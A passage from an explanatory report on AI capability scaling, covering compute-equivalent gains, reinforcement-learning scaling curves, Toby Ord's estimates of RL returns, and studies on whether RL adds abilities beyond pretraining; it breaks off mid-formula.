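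The gain was at least broad. Among the benchmarks where Epoch had scores for matching pairs of models, about 10 per cent showed essentially no improvement, and scores on most of the rest rose by more than 5 percentage points. Scores barely improved on a test of guessing where a photograph was taken and a test of creative writing.

Measurements of the Transformer, the neural network design behind most current language models, cast doubt on Ho and Berg's suggestion that reasoning was plausibly a bigger advance, at least on these benchmarks. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that small Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to the scale of training in 2017, the gain was about 77 times, and other researchers had estimated 60 and 20–50 times. A CEG of 10 therefore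 exceeds the Transformer's gain only in very small training runs.

The two figures also measure different things. The Transformer lowered the loss on text in general, while the factor of 10 applies to science and maths questions. Reasoning training may well be among the largest single advances on such questions, but that is a narrower claim than saying it was a bigger advance than the Transformer.

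More recent CEG estimates for individual techniques are hard to find. In its February 2026 review of software progress, Epoch AI still relied on the 2023 survey and the 2025 estimate for reasoning models, and noted that public data on post-training compute was too sparse to work out a trend. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, an index of its research with entries up to September 2026, lists no newer estimate. But several studies from 2026 offer evidence on whether the method works.

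### When the baseline curve flattens or falls

On many benchmarks, the scores of models without the improvement level off as compute grows. Suppose scores follow a sigmoid that levels off at 80 per cent, and a tenfold increase in compute takes a model from 40 to 70 per cent. A technique that also lifts the score from 40 to 70 then has a CEG of 10. One that lifts it to 75 has a CEG of about 25, and one that lifts it to 79 has a CEG of about 180. If a technique lifts the score to 81, the CEG doesn't exist, because no amount of compute would get a model to that score without the technique.

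A straight line avoids the ceiling but can produce unrealistic results. Minerva with majority voting, in which a model answers many times and submits its most common answer, had an estimated CEG of 1,200,000 on the MATH benchmark. Davidson and colleagues thought some of their Minerva estimates were implausibly high and blamed the straight-line assumption.

The curve can even slope downwards. On one set of algebra questions, Anthropic's 175-billion-parameter model did worse than its 52-billion-parameter model. Chain of thought helped, but the formula gave it a CEG of 0.05, which would normally mean serious harm to performance.

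Such irregularities are common among base models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin et al., 2026) analysed about 5,000 existing model evaluations and 2,000 new ones. Base models with more pretraining compute often scored lower than those with less, but the best scores after post-training rose much more consistently with compute. On MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, base models were already close to the best post-trained ones, but on hard maths problems and instruction following they were far behind. So the gains from post-training are largest on tests where a base model's score is the poorest guide to what it could do with further training.

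A flat curve may also reflect the test rather than the models. *No Second Run* (2026) reports that its model's scores on base-model benchmarks sometimes appeared to stagnate during training, while its scores after a small amount of fine-tuning kept rising. Extra pretraining was still helping, but the base-model benchmarks didn't show it. A CEG based on those benchmarks would credit post-training with abilities that came from pretraining.

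*Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) tested fine-tuning without any pretraining. Models fine-tuned heavily from scratch on one kind of problem far outscored base models on matching benchmarks, and came within 8 to 20 per cent of pretrained models given the same fine-tuning. Taken literally, the CEG would be infinite, because the models used no pretraining compute, but they did not generalise to other kinds of problem. The base models also had to answer in a strict format with no examples to follow, which lowered their scores.

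One response is to give the larger and smaller base models the same light fine-tuning before drawing the curve. Another is to start from the best post-trained scores. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a model pretrained with 10^24 operations could score up to 54 per cent on the hardest MATH problems. They also found that, at a given level of compute, attainable scores were fairly stable over time on four of their six benchmarks but kept rising in maths. Researchers could convert that rise into a CEG for newer training methods as a whole, although it would include any benefit from better pretraining data.

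*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, raises a more basic objection. It classes RLHF and RL with verifiable rewards as important changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". This is right for tasks that no base model can do at any size, such as running experiments with laboratory equipment, and Davidson and colleagues gave no CEG for most agents for the same reason. The objection is less convincing for science questions, where larger models without reasoning training do score better, so a ratio exists even if it is hard to measure.

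### Combining improvements and changing scale

Using two techniques that each have a CEG of 10 will not necessarily give a combined CEG of 100. For example, a calculator and a verifier can both reduce arithmetic mistakes, so adding one when the other is already in use fixes fewer mistakes than it would alone.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* provides the best measurement of this overlap, but for pretraining. Multiplying the separate gains from a series of changes predicted a 21.7-fold total gain, but the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. There is less evidence from post-training. In tests of AlphaCode, a programming system, adding six techniques one after another to a 1-billion-parameter model raised the share of problems solved from 6.7 to 12.2 per cent, although three of the six steps lowered the score slightly. With all six, a 300-million-parameter model beat the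 larger model with none, which implies a combined CEG above 6. If gains multiplied, six techniques with a CEG of 1.35 each would be enough to produce that.

Some techniques help only once a model is large enough. Small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use their tools, and worked examples in a prompt did little for small models. Pretraining may also have to supply certain skills first. In *Physics of Language Models* (2026), 8-billion-parameter models needed about a trillion tokens of pretraining before they began to combine two facts without writing out the intermediate step. Fine-tuning could add such missing skills only if it lasted about as long as pretraining.

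For such techniques, the CEG changes with scale. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a score without the technique and 15 points with it, and the technique makes no difference at 10^22 operations. At 10^24 operations, the technique adds 10 points, as much as a tenfold increase in compute would, so its CEG is 10. At 10^26, it adds 20 points, and its CEG is 100. An experiment on a small model would therefore miss most of the benefit the technique has for a large one.

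The term CEG is also ambiguous because it could equally well mean the compute saved while keeping the score the same. In the example, a model trained with 10^24 operations and no technique scores 20 points above the starting level. With the technique, a model needs about 2.2 × 10^23 operations to match that score, which is 4.6 times less, not 10. The two definitions agree only if the gain is the same at every scale.

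### What a CEG is still useful for

A compute-equivalent gain is most reliable when the models come from one family, have a sensible balance of parameters and data, and still score higher as compute increases, and when researchers choose the benchmarks before seeing the results. Under those conditions, it can show whether a technique is worth closer to a doubling of compute or a hundredfold increase, and whether the gain justifies the cost.

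CEG can also help regulators set safety margins. Some proposed AI rules apply only to models whose training compute exceeds a threshold, but later techniques can make a model below the threshold more dangerous. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) suggests that regulators could add a buffer expressed as equivalent pretraining compute. If they worried about what models trained with 10^26 operations could do, and expected later improvements to have a combined CEG of 10, they would set the threshold at 10^25 operations. They would need the CEG for the dangerous ability itself, such as finding flaws in software, which could be much larger or smaller than the CEG for science questions.

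A developer can compare pretraining and RL without reference to a hypothetical larger model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) divided fixed compute budgets between the two in different proportions and measured which split worked best. Forecasting a yearly rate of progress would also require knowing how often new techniques arrive.

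## How fast does capability rise with reinforcement learning compute, and how much of the gain comes from longer reasoning?

A compute-equivalent gain measures the value of one improvement at one scale. It doesn't predict the effect of making an RL run ten times larger with the same method. The Chinchilla formula predicts the effect of scaling up pretraining, and since late 2025 researchers have had a counterpart for RL. In single experiments, scores rise steeply with RL compute and then level off. Across OpenAI's early reasoning models, scores rose more slowly but over a far wider range of compute, and much of the improvement came with longer, more expensive answers.

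### A scaling formula for RL

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour) to measure how a model's pass rate changes during RL. They fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the RL compute spent, and R is the pass rate on problems held out of training. R₀ is the starting pass rate, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The formula assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of training problems.

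Suppose a model starts at a pass rate of 0.2, the ceiling is 0.6 and B is 2. The model reaches 0.4 at C_mid, 0.52 at twice C_mid and almost 0.60 at ten times C_mid, so most of the improvement happens over a narrow range of compute. In general, going from 20 to 80 per cent of the possible gain takes 16^(1/B) times as much compute.

| Steepness, B | Extra compute to go from 20 to 80 per cent of the possible gain |
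|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times |
| 1 | 16 times |
| 0.6 | about 100 times |
| 0.3 | about 10,000 times |

ScaleRL, the recipe that Khatri and colleagues settled on, had a B of about 2. Most of their experiments trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems and tested it on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. They left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours when fitting the curves because the early results made the fit unstable. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For a larger model with 16 experts, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 45,000.

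These forecasts extend to only two or three times the compute covered by the data. Predicting the second half of a run is also fairly easy once scores are levelling off. With a B of 2, a run that has reached 90 per cent of its possible gain will reach 97 per cent when its compute doubles, so even a forecast of no change would be nearly right.

The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so the formula predicts how well the model will do on similar problems. Scores on the 2024 AIME, a US school maths competition, also rose steadily. But some runs that used few problems per update stopped improving on outside tests while their pass rate on the held-out problems kept rising.

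### What moves the ceiling?

The ceiling depends on how developers run the training as well as on the model. Khatri and colleagues found that a small change, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, one of the largest effects in their study. The code that generates attempts and the code that updates the model calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the extra precision reduced this mismatch. Changing the rule that turns scores into updates also raised the ceiling considerably.

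Other changes slowed early progress but led to a higher ceiling. When the limit on each answer rose from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up better. Larger batches had a similar effect. A small experiment can therefore lead researchers to choose the wrong method, which was the main reason for fitting curves. Model size also mattered, as the larger model passed the 8-billion-parameter model's best result with a sixth of the RL compute.

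Many popular techniques, such as different ways of averaging or normalising the scores, mostly changed how quickly performance improved. Removing components one at a time from the finished ScaleRL recipe barely changed the performance ceiling. The numerical fix, for example, made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the rest of the recipe was in place, though it still helped the larger model. Some components seem to solve the same problem, so their separate gains can't simply be added together.

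### Dividing an RL budget

Two RL runs with the same total compute can give quite different results. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) treated the budget as the product of problems per batch, attempts per problem, and updates to the model. They spent about 120,000 GPU-hours on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

With a small compute budget, few attempts at each problem and many updates worked best. As the budget grew, the best number of attempts rose and then levelled off. The researchers tested up to 2,048 attempts per problem, but more than 512 brought no further benefit, and the limit was lower on hard problems. The number of problems in each batch mattered much less.

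Extra attempts made the model more consistent on problems it already solved fairly often. On hard problems, they uncovered rare solutions that RL could then reinforce. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, going from eight attempts to 512 raises the chance of at least one success from 0.8 per cent to 40 per cent.

Khatri and colleagues found that the number of attempts hardly mattered, but they varied it only from 8 to 32 and reduced the number of problems to compensate. Cheng, Xie and colleagues argue that the levelling-off is to be expected with a fixed model and a fixed set of problems. If they are right, a developer with much more compute also needs more problems or a better base model.

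*CoScale-RL* (2026) describes a method for training a model on problems it never solves. The method collects more worked solutions to these problems for fine-tuning, and moves a problem to RL only once the model sometimes gets it right. It then increases the number of attempts until RL succeeds.

Scoring the attempts can also take a lot of compute. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) separately counted the compute used to write attempts, update the model and run a reward model. With simple rule-based scores, a 3-billion-parameter model earned the most reward when about 72 per cent of the compute went to updates. With a reward model that judged each step of the reasoning, the best share for updates was about 44 per cent, partly because the judging used compute.

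However, the split that earned the most reward did not always give the most correct answers. The best runs under each scoring method got between 69.8 and 71.4 per cent of test answers right. The tests contained only 500 questions, so the sampling error is about 2 points, which is too large to tell which scoring method is better.

### Does the curve hold in other conditions?

In the middle of an S-curve, scores rise almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, so it is hard to tell from a short run whether a ceiling is near. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both an S-curve and a straight line to the first 200 steps of RL on a 14-billion-parameter model, and both fitted almost perfectly. They then continued to 350 steps, nearly doubling the compute.

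The model trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line. A second model, also trained on some programming problems, began to level off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for maths but much less so for programming and planning, where scores moved erratically. This was a harder test of forecasting than the 2025 study's because it included subjects outside the training data.

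Cheng, Huang and colleagues also derived both formulas from a simplified model in which RL gradually shifts a language model towards strategies that work. Each formula is a good approximation over a limited range of compute, but neither derivation justifies extending the formula across many orders of magnitude. Meta has reported straight-line gains for its Muse Spark model, but these were gains in training scores and may not carry over to other tasks.

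Forecasts across larger increases in compute have worked in games. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained small game-playing agents at Google DeepMind and predicted the performance of agents with up to 100 times more compute. The average game score was too irregular to extrapolate, but the researchers got good forecasts by comparing agents in pairs, counting which one scored higher in each game, and converting the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

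For each tenfold increase in compute, ratings rose by about 240 points in one game and 224 in the other. On the usual Elo scale, that means an agent would beat one trained with a tenth of its compute roughly four times in five. Whether progress looked predictable depended on the measure used. In one of the games, the best model size did not always grow with compute, and the researchers doubt that every RL environment has a scaling law.

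### Toby Ord's estimate of the returns to RL

*How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), by the University of Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, makes the most influential argument that RL scales poorly. It starts with two graphs that OpenAI published when it announced o1. One plots o1's score on AIME problems against RL compute, and the other against inference compute. Compute varies by a factor of about 100 in each graph.

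Over that range, extra RL compute raised the score from about 33 to 66 per cent, while extra inference compute raised it from about 20 to 80 per cent. Ord judged the RL line to be half as steep. Because the compute axis is logarithmic, RL would then need twice as many orders of magnitude for the same gain. Going from 20 to 80 per cent would take about 10,000 times more RL compute, or 100 times more inference compute.

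The 10,000-fold figure assumes that the points lie on an S-curve. A straight line through the RL figures gives about 4,300-fold. An S-curve running from 0 to 100 per cent with a B of 0.3 rises from 33 to 67 per cent over a hundredfold increase in RL compute and from 20 to 80 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase, which matches Ord's numbers.

Ord found some support in other OpenAI charts. One from the launch of o3 shows the AIME score rising from about 26 to 88 per cent as RL compute grew 10,000-fold across o1 and o3. By this rule, ten times more RL compute should raise scores about as much as three times more inference compute. Consistent with that, o3 had about ten times o1's RL compute and needed about a third as many tokens to match o1's scores.

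GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other tests. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL, but the comparison is weak evidence because OpenAI has not said how much RL GPT-5 received, and the two models may also have had different base models, training problems and algorithms.

Each new GPT model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pretraining compute than the one before. Two earlier estimates, one from board games, suggested that matching a 100-fold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times more inference compute. If RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference for the same gain, matching the improvement from one GPT model to the next would take about 1,000,000 times more RL compute.

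This last number is fragile because an error in either assumption changes the exponent. The table shows the effect of changing one or both.

| Inference compute needed to match 100 times more pretraining | Orders of magnitude of RL for each one of inference | RL compute needed for a GPT-sized jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 2 | 1,000,000 times |
| 1,000 times | 1.5 | about 32,000 times |
| 1,000 times | 1 | 1,000 times |
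| 100 times | 2 | 10,000 times |

One critic of Ord's argument guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude of compute as pretraining for the same gain, rather than 3 times as many. The GPT-sized jump would then require 1,000 to 10,000 times more RL compute. Returns would still be poor, but a developer could achieve much of that increase in compute within a few years.

### Thin data and better algorithms

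Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, objected that the estimate rests on slopes read from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. The missing numbers are not a serious problem, because Ord reproduces a later version of the o1 chart with relative compute values, which confirm the 100-fold range. But the direct evidence on RL compute still comes from one company and one kind of maths test.

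Epoch AI's other, more damaging objection is that the slope depends on the algorithm. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as that of the widely used GRPO method. When OpenAI developed o1 and o3, it had little reason to make RL efficient because RL was a small part of the training cost. Better algorithms and more varied training tasks have probably improved the returns since then. If the slope doubled, it would match the slope for inference compute, and Ord's factor of a million would fall to a thousand.

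That comparison calls for caution because ScaleRL's runs used much less compute than o1 and o3, and because a steep curve that soon reaches its ceiling isn't the same as steady progress over a wide range of compute. With a B of 2, as in ScaleRL, a model makes most of its possible gain with four times more compute, and then needs new problems or a better base model. OpenAI's curve, with a B of about 0.3, was still rising after a 10,000-fold increase in compute. Nobody outside the company knows whether it would have been steeper with today's methods.

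Ord is also asking what a developer gains from adding chips, which is a narrower question than how fast AI is progressing overall. Better RL algorithms raise capability whatever the slope of capability against compute, but researchers have to find them. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, a later online discussion, Ord accepts that there is room for such improvements.

### Why RL was cheap at first

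Poor returns to RL compute didn't matter much when RL was a tiny part of training. As an illustration, Ord supposes that the tenfold increase in RL from o1 to o3 raised total training compute from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pretraining compute. The developer would then have used 9 per cent more training compute to get a model that needs only a third as many tokens for the same result. The savings in tokens would easily justify the extra training for a company whose models answer questions for hundreds of millions of people.

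Each further tenfold increase gives about the same benefit on Ord's estimate, but the cost rises quickly once RL is as large as pretraining.

| RL compute as a multiple of pretraining | Total training compute, with pretraining as 1 | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8 times |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 to 100 | 11 to 101 | 9.2 times |

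Ord estimated that by late 2025 developers had increased RL compute about a million-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Another million-fold increase would make training cost about a million times more. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 chips, it would take about a million data centres with 200,000 chips each.

It is hard to say how close developers were to the high-compute part of the table. xAI published a chart in July 2025 suggesting that Grok 4 used as much compute for RL as for pretraining, but Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that level. Estimates differ even for DeepSeek, which publishes more than most. Khatri and colleagues put the RL compute for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sister model of R1, at 3.75 per cent of its pretraining compute, based on GPU-hours. Epoch AI's estimate for R1, based on arithmetic operations, was 20 per cent.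 RL compute could grow 27-fold before it equalled pretraining compute under the lower estimate, or fivefold under the higher one.

In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, Ord guessed in early 2026 that RL compute could grow roughly another tenfold before it matched pretraining compute. Developers could probably afford another tenfold increase after that, since OpenAI had already trained GPT-4.5 with about ten times the compute of GPT-4. Even at Ord's rate, the combined hundredfold increase would be worthwhile, because it would give the same gain as ten times more inference compute, or enough to raise a score on a test like AIME from 33 to 66 per cent. The limit also rises as companies buy more chips.

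More RL can be worthwhile even when its average return is low. Models can't learn some skills from pretraining, however much compute is used, because the text to learn them from doesn't exist. A company may choose to use most of its compute on RL for those skills alone.

### Dividing the gain between training and longer reasoning

RL makes a model better at using a given number of tokens and makes longer reasoning worthwhile. Ord's paper on RL scaling builds on an October 2025 analysis in which Ord tried to separate these two effects. The analysis compares Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Ord assumed was the starting point for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

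The method is to plot the reasoning model's score against the number of tokens it writes and draw a line through the points. The base model falls slightly below the line, and the vertical gap is the gain from RL at equal token use. The rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

| Test | Gain at equal token use | Further gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
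| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice competition papers) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as the base model's. RL may have added only 1 per cent to the cost of training, but getting the headline score costs about 30 times more per answer.

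Ho and Berg of Epoch AI had used the same pair of models and attributed about half the gain to training and half to longer reasoning. But even with extended reasoning switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote answers about twice as long as its predecessor's, so their figure for training included some of the benefit of extra length. Ord's comparison corrects for that, but it still relies on a single pair of models and on the same guess about the base model. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better base model, the gain from RL at equal length would be even smaller than Ord estimated.

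The share of the gain attributed to RL depends on the output length at which the models are compared. Ord compares them at the base model's short length, where the gap on MATH is 6 points. If the base model would gain nothing from writing 30 times more, the gap at the longer length would be the full 34 points, and the whole gain would be attributed to RL. RL's actual share is probably between these two estimates, since base models can make some use of extra tokens, for example by voting over many answers.

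The evidence that RL teaches models to make use of longer reasoning is fairly strong. In the token-swapping experiment, substituting a few of the RL model's tokens made the base model's solutions much longer and more accurate. Ord's percentages are therefore a good guide to what users get without paying more per answer, but they don't reliably show how capable the model would have been without RL.

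Critics made a related point about the slopes, that extra inference compute eventually stops helping and RL may raise the level at which that happens. A model without RL might therefore not match a reasoning model even with 100 times more tokens, although the o1 chart seems to imply that it could. Ord replied that RL does make longer reasoning productive, and that most of RL's value comes from this. Developers then pay for the RL once and for the longer reasoning each time someone uses it.

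Epoch AI agrees that for tasks a model can already do with enough tokens, adding inference compute often seems more efficient than adding RL. But it also points out that RL makes some tasks possible that no amount of inference compute would have allowed before, including many of the software tasks that the evaluator METR uses to measure time horizons. For those tasks, the gain from RL has no equivalent in inference compute, just as a compute-equivalent gain doesn't exist when no base model can reach the score. Because such tasks usually take many steps, the new abilities tend to cost more per use.

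### How much a model learns from each token

Ord's essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), also offers a reason why RL might be inefficient. During pretraining, the model can learn from every token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits, but late in pretraining the model can already predict much of the text, so the next token supplies about 3 bits. That agrees with Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 nats, or 2.8 bits.

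In reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail scoring, the model may write thousands of tokens before it receives a single score. On average, that score carries at most one bit of information, and it reaches this maximum only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 10 per cent it carries 0.47 bits, and at 1 per cent only 0.08.

| Kind of training | Tokens per score | Most information per token |
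|---|---|---|
| Late pretraining | No separate score | about 3 bits |
| RL on long reasoning | 10,000 | 0.0001 bits |
| RL on long agent tasks | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 bits |

The gap is therefore a factor of tens of thousands for reasoning problems, and could exceed a million for agents. The essay describes these figures as upper limits on what a model could learn, not measurements of what it does learn. Partial credit would give more than one bit per attempt. The bits also differ in value, since knowing whether a program works is usually more useful than knowing the exact wording of a website comment.

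In the Chinchilla formula, only 0.25 nats (0.36 bits) of the 1.94 lie above the floor and reflect patterns that the model could still learn. Counting only that part also shrinks the gap, by a factor of about eight, but the gap remains very large.

The essay suggests that RL works with so little information because it teaches narrow skills in depth, while pretraining teaches a bit of everything. If so, the inefficiency would make a model's abilities narrower, but it might not lower scores on the tasks that developers train for.

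If a score rises with the logarithm of compute, as a + b log C, this gap can't explain the shallow slope in OpenAI's charts. With only a ten-thousandth as much information from each unit of compute, RL's score would be a + b log(C/10,000), or (a − b log 10,000) + b log C. This shifts the line to the right but leaves its slope at b. For the slope to be shallower, RL would have to become less efficient as training goes on.

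Ord accepted the correction and said he had meant the link qualitatively. The same exchange produced a better explanation, which is that models write longer answers as RL progresses, so each score takes more compute to obtain. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers grew roughly linearly during training, from about 500 to 9,000 tokens. If length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, its slope against the logarithm of compute is half what it would be with fixed-length answers.

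That could account for a factor of two out of the three that separate RL from pretraining in Ord's estimate. The calculation is rough, and Ord was not certain of it, but it suggests that some of the inefficiency is avoidable. Developers could limit the length of answers during training, or choose problems the model solves about half the time. A shortage of varied problems may be another cause of the inefficiency, because a model learns little from further passes through a training set it has nearly exhausted. Compute used to be cheaper to increase than the supply of problems, so it grew faster. As RL becomes expensive, spending more on new problems becomes the better investment.

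### Falling token use

The cost of longer reasoning also falls over time. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to answer roughly 27 per cent of the problems correctly. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 used about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell to about a third over the eight months.

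Across a wider range of tasks, Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. The fall comes from smaller models trained using larger ones, more concise reasoning, more efficient software and cheaper chips. At a tenfold yearly fall, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after.

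These savings weaken the claim that longer reasoning is a lasting expense, but people who always want the best available results still pay for long answers from the newest model, because developers use each saving to attempt harder tasks. The trend may also be slower than it looks. Epoch AI notes that small models trained on a larger model's output tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use, and that below some size a model may be unable to do demanding agent work however well it is trained.

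## Does pretraining limit what reinforcement learning can add?

Each RL scaling curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted applies to one base model. A developer can also pretrain a better base model, and how much that matters depends on what RL does, which researchers dispute. Some think RL only brings out abilities the base model already has, by making rare successes common. Others think it can also create new abilities.

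The first view implies a limit. Suppose a base model solves 20 per cent of a set of problems on its first attempt, and 70 per cent at least once in a very large number of attempts. If RL can only make existing solutions more likely, it can add at most 50 percentage points, however much compute the developer uses. Going beyond 70 per cent would take better pretraining, or training on reasoning written by a stronger model. If RL can create abilities, this limit doesn't apply.

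The two views are hard to separate because a language model gives every sequence of tokens a probability above zero, so every base model can in principle already write every solution. In practice, it matters whether a solution is common enough for RL to find. A solution with a probability of one in 10,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in 1,024 attempts, but one with a probability of one in a billion almost certainly won't appear. Researchers therefore compare pass@k before and after RL, often with k in the hundreds.

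### Base models catch up over many attempts

The best-known evidence for a limit comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RL on maths, programming and visual reasoning. The RL-trained models did better with a few attempts at each problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model with 128 attempts solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its RL-trained version.

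RL can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. In an invented example, a base model solves each of ten problems on 5 per cent of attempts. After RL, it solves six of them on 80 per cent of attempts and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 rises from 5 to 48 per cent, but its pass@256 falls from nearly 100 to 60 per cent. In one training run by Yue and colleagues, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 fell.

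Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success. Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would have a 64 per cent chance of including the right one. To check for this, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. Of the hardest problems the base model got right, it had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 on GSM8K and five of six on AIME. The pattern was the same in programming, where a wrong program is very unlikely to pass every test by luck.

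Distillation had a different effect from RL. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. A model of that size could therefore learn the abilities that RL had failed to add.

Even if the limit is real, the six RL algorithms tested were far from reaching it. With each one, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Better RL could therefore improve performance a lot without giving the model any new ability.

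The evidence for a strict limit is weaker than the evidence that pass@k often falls. The claim that RL-trained models reason only in ways the base model already could rests partly on the probability the base model assigned to their answers on just two AIME problems. The RL runs were also fairly small. Raising the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32 improved pass@k slightly, and Yue and colleagues left open whether a model trained with much more RL would eventually overtake the base model.

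### Evidence for new abilities

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a study from Nvidia, tested longer and more varied training by running RL on a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps. The training used about 136,000 problems in maths, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the original failed at however many attempts it got. Pass@1 on logic puzzles rose by about 55 points, though part of that gain may come from learning the expected answer format. The gains in pass@k were largest where the original model was weakest. The original model had already learned long reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 through distillation, so the result doesn't show what RL can do with a plain base model.

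Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built families of programming problems that their starting models never solved in many attempts. On some families, RL earned almost no reward for a long time before accuracy jumped to nearly 100 per cent, but on others it failed completely. The RL algorithm, GRPO, learns nothing when every attempt at a problem gets the same score, so the researchers first gave partial credit to programs that passed some of the tests. Whether RL can teach a model to solve a problem therefore depends on how the developer scores attempts, as well as on the base model.

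Another way to create an ability is to combine existing ones. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented functions that transform strings of text and taught a model each function separately. They then used RL to reward correct answers to nested functions, such as f(g(x)). The model learned to solve combinations it had not seen, including ones nested more deeply than those in training. Ordinary next-token training on the same data did not have this effect.

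Later experiments give conflicting evidence about how much a model must have learned before RL. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models learned to solve chains of small algebra problems. RL extended this skill to chains of three to five problems if the earlier fine-tuning had included chains of two. Without any chains in the fine-tuning data, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each problem separately. Yuan and colleagues used a language model whose pretraining text presumably contained many nested functions, so it may already have had some ability to combine functions before RL.

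*OMEGA* (2025) tested the same idea in more realistic mathematics. After RL on two separate skills, models often scored above 69 per cent on each, but in almost all cases they failed on problems that needed both. Accuracy on problems that needed a new kind of strategy stayed near zero. By contrast, *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* used an artificial language, with pretraining data that the researchers knew completely. After RL, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, even with far more attempts.

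Together, these results suggest that RL can produce solutions the base model would almost never write, mainly by combining skills the model already has, but that it rarely teaches new skills. The base model's pass@k therefore underestimates what the model can solve after RL, though RL still depends on the skills learned in pretraining. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that developers can raise the limit by choosing the order of problems, since a problem the model never solves gives RL no successful reasoning to reinforce.

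### A joint law for pretraining and RL

Pass@k experiments show whether a limit exists, but not how much more RL adds when pretraining is better. Measuring that requires training many models with different amounts of pretraining and RL. This is very expensive with ordinary language models, so *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026), by Jingyan Shen and colleagues, used chess.

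The researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games from the website Lichess. They then fine-tuned the models on written-out lines of possible play, and finally trained them with RL on chess puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it got every move of the solution right. The main analysis covers 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, with models of 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. Chess suits this study because a program can check every move and the researchers knew exactly which games each model had seen.

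They summarised the results in one formula:

R = f(L) + g(N,T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

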